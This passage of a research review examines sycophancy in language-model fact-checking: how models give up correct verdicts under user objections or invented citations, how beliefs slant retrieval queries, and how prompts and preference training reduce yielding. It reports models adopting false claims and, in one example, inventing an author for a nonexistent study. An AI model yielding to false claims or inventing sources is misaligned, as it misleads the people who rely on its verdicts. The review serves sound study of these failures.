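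In a much larger comparison, *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 500 health questions, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. The claim came either with the question or as an objection after the model had answered correctly. The user cited nothing, cited an invented article, or cited invented guidelines and said that leading experts agreed. The researchers also varied the user's stated role and whether the prompt contained the verified answer. They ran every combination ten times, for 1.2 million trials.

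| Support for the false claim | Gave in when the claim came with the question | Gave in when the claim came after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert agreement | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| All trials | 2.53% | 6.99% |

Models gave in to a false claim 2.8 times as often when it was raised as an objection to their answer as when it came with the question. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. After an objection, a response counted as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or substantially retreated from the correct answer, but when the claim came with the question, a response counted only if it adopted the claim. The study also had no neutral follow-up to show how many answers would have changed without a false claim.

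Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, used neutral requests to recheck an answer as a control in a test on medical exam questions. These requests left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost unchanged, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, from 91.2% to an average of 84.6%. Claude's accuracy fell to 48.6% when the follow-up said that a senior clinician, colleagues or some other source favoured a wrong option, but only to 89.3% when the suggestion came in the first message. GPT-4.1 lost 3 points when the suggestion came later and less than half a point when it came first. The early and late suggestions were worded differently, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

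Ping and colleagues also found an effect of claimed expertise, which earlier studies had found to be very small. After an answer, models gave in to 9.0% of objections from physicians and 5.1% from laypeople. But the layperson's claim began "I read online that", so the source of the claim changed along with the speaker. Models also gave in more often to medical students (8.2%) than to nurse practitioners (5.8%), which expertise would not explain.

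### Why did invented sources help in one arrangement and not the other?

Invented sources made the user's false claim more persuasive in the first message but less persuasive after the model had answered. To investigate why, Ping and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of two of the models. They had GPT-5.2 label each sentence in about 236,000 traces, all from trials in which the prompt contained the verified answer. When the user cited invented sources, the models used 24.1% of their sentences to assess the user and the user's evidence if they had already answered, and 18.2% if everything came in the first message.

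The researchers suggest that a model given the question, the false claim and the citation together may treat the citation as support because it has to answer and check the evidence in one pass. A model that has already answered can use its second pass to check the citation. In one example, Qwen3-235B identified a citation as implausible after it had answered. When the same kind of citation came with the question, the model invented an author and a method for the nonexistent study.

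However, the averages give only limited support to this explanation. Across all trials, including those without a citation, the models still spent more of their reasoning assessing the user when the belief came after an answer (21.7%) than when it came in the first message (16.3%). If a third of the traces had no citation, as the design implies, citations raised this share by about 7 points after an answer and about 6 points in a first message. These increases are similar, even though citations had opposite effects on how often the models gave in under the two arrangements.

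Another possible explanation is that the wording of the objection changed along with the evidence. The objection without a source ended "Are you sure about your previous answer?" With an invented article, it ended "Could you reconsider your answer?", and with invented guidelines, "I really think you need to reconsider." The question about certainty may have prompted the model to change its answer, so removing it could reduce yielding even if the citation had no effect. When the user stated the belief in the first message, all three versions ended by asking whether the user's understanding was correct.

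The reasoning traces are consistent with this account but don't prove it. After an objection, models gave in less than 2% of the time when their reasoning contained few sentences about their own earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when such sentences made up more than 40% of it. But a model that is changing its answer has reason to discuss the old one anyway, so the self-doubt may be part of the switch rather than its cause. A cleaner test would keep the closing question the same and add or remove only the citation.

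The reversal also differed between models. Mistral-Small-24B accounted for about half of the overall drop after an answer, giving in 14.8% of the time when the user cited no source and 6.6% when the user cited invented guidelines. Qwen2.5-72B gave in most often when the user cited one invented article, at 12.6%, and about 7.9% of the time otherwise.

Manczak and colleagues' results show that models don't always scrutinize late evidence carefully. In one follow-up, the user wrote "I found this relevant information" and added several sentences of plausible medical text favouring a wrong option. Accuracy fell to 13.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 47.8% for GPT-4.1, much lower than after a bare suggestion. By contrast, Ping and colleagues' invented article consisted only of a journal name, a year and a claim that it supported the user. Models may be more likely to doubt a citation with no content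 than a passage that makes a plausible argument.

### Long histories

Earlier conversations can make a model more agreeable even when the user hasn't objected to anything. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

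With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such a response 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36%. Adding a student's conversations raised Gemini's rate by 12 points and Claude's by 2. Adding a profile that a model had distilled from those conversations raised Gemini's rate by 45 points and Claude's by 33. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversations had the larger effect, raising the rate by 25 points. Neither addition changed GPT-5.1's rate significantly.

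Prompt length may also matter. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 points in Gemini. The Llama figures are less reliable because Jain and colleagues had to exclude many histories that made the model's output nonsensical.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics. Their explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversation history. A fact-checker with a memory of past conversations might similarly respond to a belief that the user never stated in the current one. But Jain and colleagues tested advice and political explanations, so it is still unknown whether a long history changes factual verdicts.

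### An objection with the evidence still in the prompt

A test that stops at the first verdict can miss how the model responds when the user objects, even if the supporting documents remain in the prompt. The closest evidence comes from trials in which Ping and colleagues kept the verified answer in the system prompt throughout the conversation.

| Prompt | Gave in when the claim came with the question | Gave in when the claim came after the answer |
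|---|---|---|
| Without the verified answer | 3.73% | 7.80% |
| With the verified answer | 1.34% | 6.30% |

The verified answer reduced yielding by about two-thirds when the false claim came with the question, but by only a fifth when it came as an objection. A developer who tested only false claims that came with the question would see a failure rate of 1.3% and miss the 6.3% rate after an objection. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, the corresponding rates were 1.6% and 12.0%.

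The raw rates probably understate how much the verified answer protects against a later objection. Only conversations with a correct first answer counted, and the verified answer raised the share of correct first answers from 83.4% to 96.6%. The conversations counted with the verified answer therefore included more questions that the models could not answer reliably by themselves, and the models may have been easier to sway on those questions. A regression that accounts for differences between questions and models still shows weaker protection after an objection. The odds of giving in to an objection were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer as with it, compared with 4.9 times as high when the claim came with the question.

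Models gave in to the user's belief most often on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk. They did so on 13.7% of these questions across both arrangements, even with the verified answer in the prompt. This is a concern for fact-checking because many claims people want checked involve such figures.

However, these trials did not use retrieved documents. The prompt presented the text as the verified correct answer, which a search engine can't do for a web page. A real page may also need interpretation, and other pages may contradict it. These differences could make a verdict based on retrieved pages easier to overturn. But a page that explains its evidence might make the verdict harder to overturn than a bare answer does, and the newest commercial models may change their verdicts less often after an objection than these open models do.

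No published study appears to have tested what happens when a model checks a claim against retrieved documents, gives a correct verdict, and then faces an unsupported objection with the documents still in the prompt. Ping and colleagues compared their design with five earlier medical studies and reported that only one, by Manczak and colleagues, had varied whether the prompt contained a verified answer, and only in part. One of the other four, *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* by Kim, Luo and colleagues, tested ten commercial models under escalating pushback. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) examines fact-checking conversations that continue after the first verdict, but the feedback came from experts trying to improve the verdict. Even then, a model didn't always use all of the feedback, and in one example it failed to give a new verdict.

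Evidence may have more effect if it comes after the user's objection. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly push a wrong answer on seven open models, then withdraw the claim or ask the model to ignore it. The false claim often still influenced the model's answer. When Shnaidman instead added trusted evidence after the pressure, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, even though the user's claims were still in the conversation. That evidence came from the benchmark, so it was probably much clearer than an ordinary search result. Shnaidman also didn't compare the same evidence before and after the pressure, so the experiment can't show whether presenting the documents again after an objection would help a fact-checker.

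## Does the user's belief change which evidence is retrieved?

Most experiments so far fixed the documents in advance, so the user's belief could not affect the search. Others show that slanted wording changes which pages a search returns, but the measured effects on verdicts are mostly modest. None let a user's stated belief in a popular myth shape a search of the open web, where the danger seems greatest.

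### How a belief gets into a query

The simplest way for a user's belief to affect retrieval is for the system to use the user's message as its query. A keyword method such as BM25 scores a passage higher when it shares more words with the query, especially rare ones. *Dense retrieval* converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true.

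For the Great Wall claim, these queries would probably favour different pages:

| Query | Pages it favours |
|---|---|
| "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" | Question-and-answer pages and fact-checks, such as NASA's |
| "Why is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" | Pages that repeat the myth and explain it by the wall's size |
| "Great Wall of China not visible from the Moon" | Pages that debunk the myth |

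The slant is only partial, because a page that debunks the myth has to state it and so contains many of the same words. Even the first query may not be fully neutral. A project description from Monash University gives "Does supplement X prevent disease Y?" as an example of a leading question that can produce an answer that cites the positive trials and leaves out the negative ones.

People are unlikely to correct for this themselves. According to the psychological research reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who check a belief rarely look for evidence against it. Search engines then return results that match their queries, and people don't notice that the results are a skewed sample.

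A belief can also enter the search when the model writes the queries itself and takes the user's view as given.

### What a supporting page is worth

A page that supports a claim is weaker evidence if the search would probably have found such a page even if the claim were false. The figures in this table are invented, and the likelihood ratios follow from Bayes' rule.

| | Neutral search | Slanted search |
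|---|---|---|
| Finds support when the claim is true | 80% | 95% |
| Finds support when the claim is false | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio if it finds support | 8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio if it finds none | 1/4.5 | 1/8 |

If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, a supporting page from the neutral search raises that to 89%, while one from the slanted search raises it to only 61%. A model that treated both pages alike would be far too confident after the slanted search, and would make this mistake on 60% of false claims.

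The error grows with the number of pages. Three supporting pages from the slanted search would multiply the odds by about 4 if they were independent, but a model that gave each one a ratio of 8 would multiply the odds by 512.

A slanted search that finds no support, on the other hand, is stronger evidence against the claim than a neutral search with the same result. If even a query asking why the wall is visible brings up only pages saying that it isn't, the claim is probably false. A slanted search can therefore be useful to a model that considers the query as well as what the pages say.

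### Different pages, similar verdicts

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that slanted queries change which pages are retrieved. Bakke and Heggelund used HerO, an open fact-checking system in which a language model writes an imaginary fact-checking passage about a claim and the system then searches for real text that resembles it. For 500 real-world claims, they had Llama 3.1 8B write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view.

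Of all the documents that the supporting and refuting searches found, only 42% appeared in both sets, but the verdicts changed little. Compared with the unmodified system, the supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the refuting passages changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

These are net changes, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The slant was also weaker than intended for some doubtful claims. Llama refused at least once to write a supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes Covid-19. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the different documents may have contained much the same information, or that the model relied on a few key pieces of evidence. Either way, the result depends on the collection, since a slanted query can't retrieve misleading pages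 that aren't there. The slant in this experiment came from the instructions to the model rather than from a belief stated by a user.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,610 questions from Natural Questions to include false beliefs, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" The table shows how often Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, answered correctly with each method of choosing passages.

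| Method of choosing passages | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.4% | 28.0% |
| Contriever, a dense method | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| Reranker trained on slanted queries | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| Evidence Critic | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The first two methods lost 4 to 6 points, but slanted retrieval may not explain the whole loss. A third of the rewritten questions contained an unrelated sentence, such as a fact about mantis shrimp, instead of a false belief. The model also read the rewritten question when it answered, so a false belief could mislead it even if the search returned the same passages. Liu and colleagues report how highly each method ranked passages containing the answer, but only for the rewritten questions, so these rankings don't show how much the false beliefs changed the search.

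Liu and colleagues' method, the Evidence Critic, ranks passages by how well they help a model answer correctly when the question is slanted. To train it, they had a larger model answer five slanted versions of each question from one passage at a time. A passage's score was the share of versions that the model answered correctly, and a smaller model learned to predict that score. On slanted questions, the Evidence Critic beat the reranker trained on the same slanted queries by 4.6 points, while on the original questions the two were almost equal. But the test used the same three kinds of slant as the training. When they left false premises out of the training, accuracy on that kind of question fell from 50.2% to 45.4%.

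### Keeping the belief out of the search

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) varied the user's stated belief when asking four models about 50 myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The user either stated the myth plainly, wrote "I truly believe" before it, or claimed to be very sceptical of it. Without documents in the prompt, the models endorsed more myths when the user claimed to believe them. When the prompt also contained a passage from a web search, the user's wording made much less difference.

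But the search query contained only the myth and left out the user's opinion, so the belief could not affect which passage the system retrieved. The experiment therefore shows that retrieved text can reduce the effect of a belief on the answer, but it does not test whether a belief affects the search.

Koopman and Zuccon also replaced the search result with a passage that a model had written in support of the myth. This shows what could happen if a slanted search returned only evidence for the myth. Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed 10% of the myths with an ordinary search result and 51% with the supporting passage. GPT-4o endorsed 41% with the supporting passage, but Llama 4 endorsed only 4%.

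*Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?* (Wan, Venditti and colleagues, 2026) examines confirmation bias in RAG systems on scientific claims. According to Monash University's description, these systems can systematically prefer evidence that confirms a query's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, describe the study as measuring this bias on paired scientific claims, both when a system reranks passages and when it generates an answer. The study therefore seems to concern the framing of the claim rather than a belief the user states about it.

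### Agents that write their own queries

A search agent chooses each query after reading the results of the last one, so it could look for confirmation even when the user's first message was neutral. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in eleven models playing a game in which they proposed triples to work out a hidden rule. The models often proposed triples that would confirm their current guess instead of ones that might disprove it. Instructions such as to consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The game involved no web search and no user belief, but choosing a triple to test is similar to choosing a query.

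In November 2026, Pagadala and colleagues tested real searches by giving two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, 100 difficult questions and a search tool covering about 100,000 documents. Before the search, the conversation contained either no guess or a right or wrong one, stated by the user or in the model's own earlier turn. The wrong guess was usually an answer the model had given without searching. The third column shows how often the model's answer matched the wrong guess, including in runs where the conversation never mentioned it.

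| Model and guess | Correct answers | Answers matching the wrong guess | Answer-bearing pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 29% | 2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5, wrong | 26% | 10% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5, right | 46% | 2% | 57.9% |
| Nemotron, none | 13% | 3% | 24.6% |
| Nemotron, wrong | 19% | 21% | 31.4% |
| Nemotron, right | 34% | 1% | 35.2% |

Qwen3.5's queries mentioned the wrong guess 9 percentage points more often when the conversation contained it than when the conversation contained no guess, and Nemotron's mentioned it 2 points more often. But the guess did not noticeably change which pages Qwen3.5 found. Pagadala and colleagues compared the first 50 pages from different runs using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the pages in two sets that appear in only one of them. The distance was 63.9% between a run with the wrong guess and one without, and 63.8% between two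 runs without any guess. Without the second comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken chance differences for an effect of the guess.

In these runs, the wrong guess therefore seems to have affected the answer mainly through the model's judgement. But a right guess helped both models find more of the pages containing the answer, presumably because the right name is a useful search term. A system that removed every user belief from its queries would lose this help.

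Wrong guesses may have affected the search so little because the questions were obscure, and few pages are likely to support a wrong answer to an obscure question. Many pages support the Great Wall myth, so a query that assumes the myth is true can return many more supporting pages. The comparison of pages also used guesses the model had made in an earlier turn, rather than guesses from the user.

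The models adopted a wrong guess more often when it came from the user than when it came from their own earlier turn, by 8.3 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.0 points for Nemotron. When the two guesses were worded identically, the average difference disappeared, although Qwen3.5 still adopted the user's guess more often than its own, and Nemotron adopted it less often.

### Can an agent correct itself once the evidence is there?

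Better search results don't help if the model doesn't read the right page. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20 in runs with a wrong guess, the share of answer-bearing pages found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. When they put an answer-bearing page at the top of the first results for a smaller set of about 25 questions, the agents opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs.

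Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested self-correction without search. They gave four models passages containing the right answer, along with each model's earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. Three models still answered 93% to 95% of the questions correctly, within two points of their accuracy without the wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When a user instead claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user,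 possibly because the passages didn't support what it was asked to confirm.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated search errors from judgement errors on 293 claims, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. No user stated a belief, and the basic system used the claim's own wording as its search query. In small collections containing only evidence chosen by human annotators, it retrieved all the required evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still got 78 of the 293 verdicts wrong, including 56 where the model had all the evidence in its prompt.

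One of these errors concerned a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a passage that contradicted the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A tester who saw only the final verdict could have blamed the search, even though it had found the contradicting passage.

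Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system searched full collections instead of small ones. On the claims based on Wikipedia, nearly all the loss came from claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections, which often contained nothing on the subject, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The larger collection supplied related pages, and the model usually treated them as settling the claim. A query built around a user's belief could cause the same error, since it may return pages that discuss the subject without settling the claim.

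More elaborate searches gave no clear improvement. An agent that chose its own searches ended with complete evidence for 85 of 128 Wikipedia claims, compared with 109 for a single search using the claim itself. Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because rerunning the single-search system changed 32 of 293 verdicts, even though all but one of the prompts were identical.

### Searching for disproof

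If slanted searches favour confirmation, a system can also search for evidence against its answer. In *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025), a language model drafts an answer from an ordinary search, then writes queries intended to find evidence against the draft. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If any estimate reaches 50%, the model rewrites the answer using both sets of passages.

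Ravishankara tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead people to repeat misconceptions. The comparison included two other self-checking methods. Self-RAG assesses whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and CRAG can search again if the evidence looks inadequate. All three used GPT-4o with the same limit on searches. The original Self-RAG relies on special training, but this version imitated it with prompts.

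| Method | Accuracy, standard collection | Accuracy, collection with extra counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CRAG | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.8% | 80.1% |

FVA-RAG rewrote 24.5% of its drafts with the first collection and 29.3% with the second. It got some questions wrong that the other methods got right. With the second collection, it missed 60 questions that Self-RAG got right, but got 124 right that Self-RAG missed.

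Ravishankara presents the system as a remedy for "retrieval sycophancy", in which a search returns evidence for a user's false premise. But the experiment never varied a user's belief. One question, for example, asks in neutral wording about a common television myth, that defibrillation is recommended for a cardiac flatline. The results show that the system corrects misconceptions, whether they came from the retrieved pages or the model's memory, but not that a user's belief had slanted the first search. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the disproof queries from that of the classifier and the rewriting step.

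A search for disproof is also slanted, and a contradiction means less if such searches often find one for true answers too. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless passages, then with three independent passages per draft, it would send 14% of correct drafts for a needless rewrite. TruthfulQA is a favourable test because its questions tend to elicit mistakes, whereas a fact-checker's users are sometimes right. Wang and colleagues, who trained the OpenFC search agent, argue that a fact-checker should look for both supporting and disconfirming evidence.

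### Search assistants in everyday use

None of these studies gave a deployed search assistant, such as ChatGPT with web search, the same claim with and without a user's stated belief. The study of commercial chatbots as news intermediaries came close, but its false premises could have misled the models either while searching or while reading the pages.

Laboratory searches may not predict what everyday assistants find. Wang and colleagues removed professional fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim, so that their system could not copy a finished verdict. An everyday assistant may find such pages, and even a slanted query could bring them up because they repeat the myth's wording. But the open web also contains far more pages that support popular myths than a small research collection does.

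A test could separate the belief's effect on the search from its effect on how the model judges the evidence. The tester would save the pages from a neutral search and from a search made after the user states a belief, then give each set to the model with and without the belief in the prompt. Suppose, for a set of false claims, the model returns "refuted" 90% of the time with the neutral pages and no belief. If adding only the belief lowers that to 85%, and changing only the pages lowers it to 70%, the belief does more harm through the search than through the model's judgment of the pages. The tester would also need to repeat the neutral search to control for variation between searches.

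## What makes verdicts follow the evidence without making models stubborn?

Remedies for sycophancy can make a model more likely to reject valid corrections as well as users' mistakes. After Shapira and colleagues made GPT-5.6 and Claude models less responsive to users, the models also followed reliable sources less often. Evaluations of a remedy should therefore measure both the correct verdicts it saves and the useful corrections it blocks.

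### Instructions about which source to use

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Shuowei Li and colleagues tested three such sentences on Qwen3-8B. They instructed the model to answer only from its own knowledge in the first, only from the user's statement in the second, and only from the document in the third.

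With reasoning on, the model kept 45.3% of its correct answers when faced with a wrong assertion. The own-knowledge instruction raised that share to 56.5%, while the user-only instruction lowered it to 33.2%. The own-knowledge instruction didn't make the model accept correct assertions less often, so the researchers recommend it as a simple way to make a model more reliable.

That willingness is odd, because the model was instructed to "completely ignore any statements from users or documents". A model that obeyed would have kept nearly all of its answers, right or wrong. Qwen3-8B instead gave up 43.5% of its correct answers and still accepted corrections, so the instruction seems to have worked as a mild warning. This may be partly because the model wrote out its reasoning without the instruction, which appeared only when it had to choose a final letter. But the pattern was similar with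 reasoning off, when the instruction was there from the start.

A fact-checker that did obey the instruction would be wrong whenever its memory was wrong and the page was right, and it couldn't check anything that happened after its training. The document-only instruction lowered resistance to wrong assertions, although it looks like a better fit for fact-checking. It required the model to ignore its own knowledge as well as the user. The published figure averages cases where the user was wrong with cases where the document was wrong, so the model may have resisted users better and documents worse.

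None of the three sentences gave the instruction a fact-checker needs, which is to set aside the user's opinion and weigh the documents against what the model knows. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of long conversations, came a little closer with "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user," but its next sentence told the model to evaluate using its own knowledge. A prompt for fact-checking would have to mention the retrieved pages.

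### What the instruction costs when the user is right

Liu and colleagues asked three Chinese models yes-or-no questions without giving them documents. They tested an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless the facts supported it. The table shows the change in percentage points from adding the instruction while keeping the user's stated belief the same.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct answers, user wrong | Wrong answers, user wrong | Correct answers, user right |
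|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | +2.7 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen | On | +7.2 | −7.9 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek | Off | −0.1 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek | On | −3.2 | −4.1 | −6.7 |
| Doubao | Off | −4.3 | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao | On | −4.5 | +0.4 | −3.6 |

When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings. If users were right half the time, it would lower overall accuracy in four of the six and raise it by less than a point in the other two.

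For Qwen with reasoning on, the instruction worked roughly as intended. Without it, accuracy was 14.9 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong. The instruction cut that gap to 1.1 points and left accuracy slightly higher than when the user stated no belief. Accuracy with correct users fell by 6.6 points because the model no longer got help from the user's answer.

The instruction mainly made DeepSeek and Doubao answer "Uncertain" more often. With reasoning off, about a fifth of the answers that had been correct despite a mistaken user became "Uncertain". Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer minus one and "Uncertain" zero, DeepSeek without reasoning scores higher with the instruction, whether the user is right or wrong. Doubao without reasoning gains 5.0 points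 per 100 questions when the user is wrong and loses 4.9 when the user is right.

Other differences between the prompts, rather than the warning about the user, may explain the added hesitation. Only the prompts with the warning told the model to answer "Uncertain" when it lacked confidence, the question was ambiguous or reliable information was missing. Those prompts also reported the user's belief in the third person, whereas in the others the user spoke directly. A cleaner test would define the three answers in every prompt and vary only the warning.

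### Training on right and wrong assertions

Training can change how a model responds to assertions more deeply than a sentence in the prompt can. In 2023, Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples to stop them from following users' incorrect opinions. This worked best after the researchers removed claims the model didn't know the answer to, since a model can hardly learn to stand by what it knows from a claim it knows nothing about.

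Shuowei Li and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B on common-sense and mathematics questions. Plain training used the questions alone. In mixed training, 70% of the examples also contained assertions from a user, a document or both, some right and some wrong. The last two columns give accuracy when all the assertions in the prompt were wrong and when all were right.

| Model and training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy, assertions wrong | Accuracy, assertions right |
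|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 18% | 92% | 10.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 31% | 88% | 21.4% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 67% | 65% | 51.7% | 89.6% |
| Llama3-8B, none | 25% | 86% | 16.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama3-8B, plain | 38% | 79% | 27.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama3-8B, mixed | 59% | 65% | 44.3% | 85.8% |

Mixed training made Qwen3-8B nearly four times as likely to keep a correct answer, but it also accepted fewer corrections. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how often the assertions are right. If that share is *p*, the untrained and trained models are equally accurate when

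96.7*p* + 10.7(1 − *p*) = 89.6*p* + 51.7(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.85. Mixed training therefore helps Qwen3-8B when fewer than 85% of the assertions are right, and the corresponding figure for Llama3-8B is 78%. A search engine that nearly always returned sound pages could be above that line. Users who come to a fact-checker with popular myths are well below it.

The same model needs to handle both users and documents, but it would learn from this training to trust them equally, because they were right equally often in the examples. A mix in which documents are right more often than users might teach a more useful distinction, but the researchers didn't try one. They also tested the models on the same kinds of questions and sentence templates used in training. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by about 2 points at most, so the training did little damage elsewhere.

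### Pressure and evidence, tested separately

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues measured both yielding and updating in four small open models, before and after training. Each model first answered a question with no feedback, then received one of three messages. In the pressure condition, the user wrote "I think the answer is", named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence condition, the message began with "Here is a reference note", followed by text supporting the right answer. The third condition presented the same text as the user's own claim by beginning with "I think".

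The questions came from four sets, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, mathematics and fact verification. Each question in the fact-verification set, EX-FEVER, is whether a claim is true or false, and the evidence is an explanation supplied with the dataset. These are the rates on EX-FEVER before any training.

| Model | Correct answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same text as a user's claim |
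|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.2% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.8% | 86.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.4% | 86.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 81.2% | 45.6% |

Wording the note as the user's own claim lowered the correction rate by 21 to 36 points on EX-FEVER, and by 7 to 15 points on average over all four sets. The text contained the facts in either form, so the models could have checked the claim against it, even if some caution about users is reasonable. In the three models other than Qwen, a user who offered only a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" changed more verdicts than a user who offered real evidence. The pressure message may have had an advantage because in it the user named an answer and asked the model to reconsider, and the evidence messages included neither.

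Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred response kept a correct answer when the user pushed back in the anti-pressure pairs, and corrected a wrong answer after evidence in the updating pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, in percentage points.

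| Training | Yielding to pressure | Correction by a reference note | Correction by a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Updating only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both together | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training the model only to resist pressure prevented fewer capitulations than useful corrections. A developer who measured only capitulations would have considered it a success.

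EX-FEVER may exaggerate this trade-off because it has only two answers, so any change from a wrong answer is a correction, whether or not the model understood the evidence. A model that always switched after the second message would score 100% on both yielding and updating, and one that never switched would score zero on both. Untrained Llama-3.1 behaved much like the model that always switched, so training it to switch less often was bound to lower both rates unless it also learned to tell the messages apart. On the obscure facts, where a correction requires finding the right name in the note, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised correction by 9.6. But having only two answers can't be the whole explanation, because on the mathematics questions, which have five options, correction by a reference note fell by 18.3 points and correction by a user's claim fell by 53.2.

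Training on both kinds of pairs kept most of the resistance on EX-FEVER without losing corrections, at least in Llama-3.1. In Llama-3.2, corrections from a reference note still fell by 24.3 points after joint training. Across all models and question sets, Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 7 of 16 cases after joint training. Joint training looks more promising than this count suggests, because the count includes any case where one rate improves and another worsens, however slightly. Gemma's only trade-off, for example, was on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 15.4 points and corrections from a user's claim rose by 4.9, while corrections from a reference note fell by half a point.

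But anti-pressure training made Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training, yield more on all four sets. In the joint training data, updating examples made up 72% of the pairs for Llama-3.1 and 44% for Qwen. The researchers didn't vary this proportion within a model, so they may not have found the best mix.

### Do yielding and updating share the same machinery?

To find out why yielding and updating tend to be correlated, Ma and colleagues estimated which of a model's neurons contributed most to each. On EX-FEVER, 68% to 86% of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating, compared with less than 0.03% expected from random selection. The average changes in internal activity for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 across the models and question sets (1 means identical directions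 and 0 means unrelated ones).

Some of this overlap may come from neurons that respond to any second message. The researchers compared both the pressure and the evidence with a run that had no second message, so these neurons would appear in both lists. Using a neutral follow-up for comparison, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have removed them. Even so, the overlap fits the training results and may help explain why crudely suppressing one behaviour can weaken the other.

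A more precise method might separate yielding from updating. Ma and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity along the yielding and updating directions, both before and after removing the part the two directions shared. They counted a setting as selective if it didn't increase yielding and improved both kinds of correction. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. But the gains were tiny. On about 120 test questions, the best setting for Llama-3.1 kept about five more answers correct under pressure and led to three more corrections when the model saw a reference note. The researchers had also picked that setting from many.

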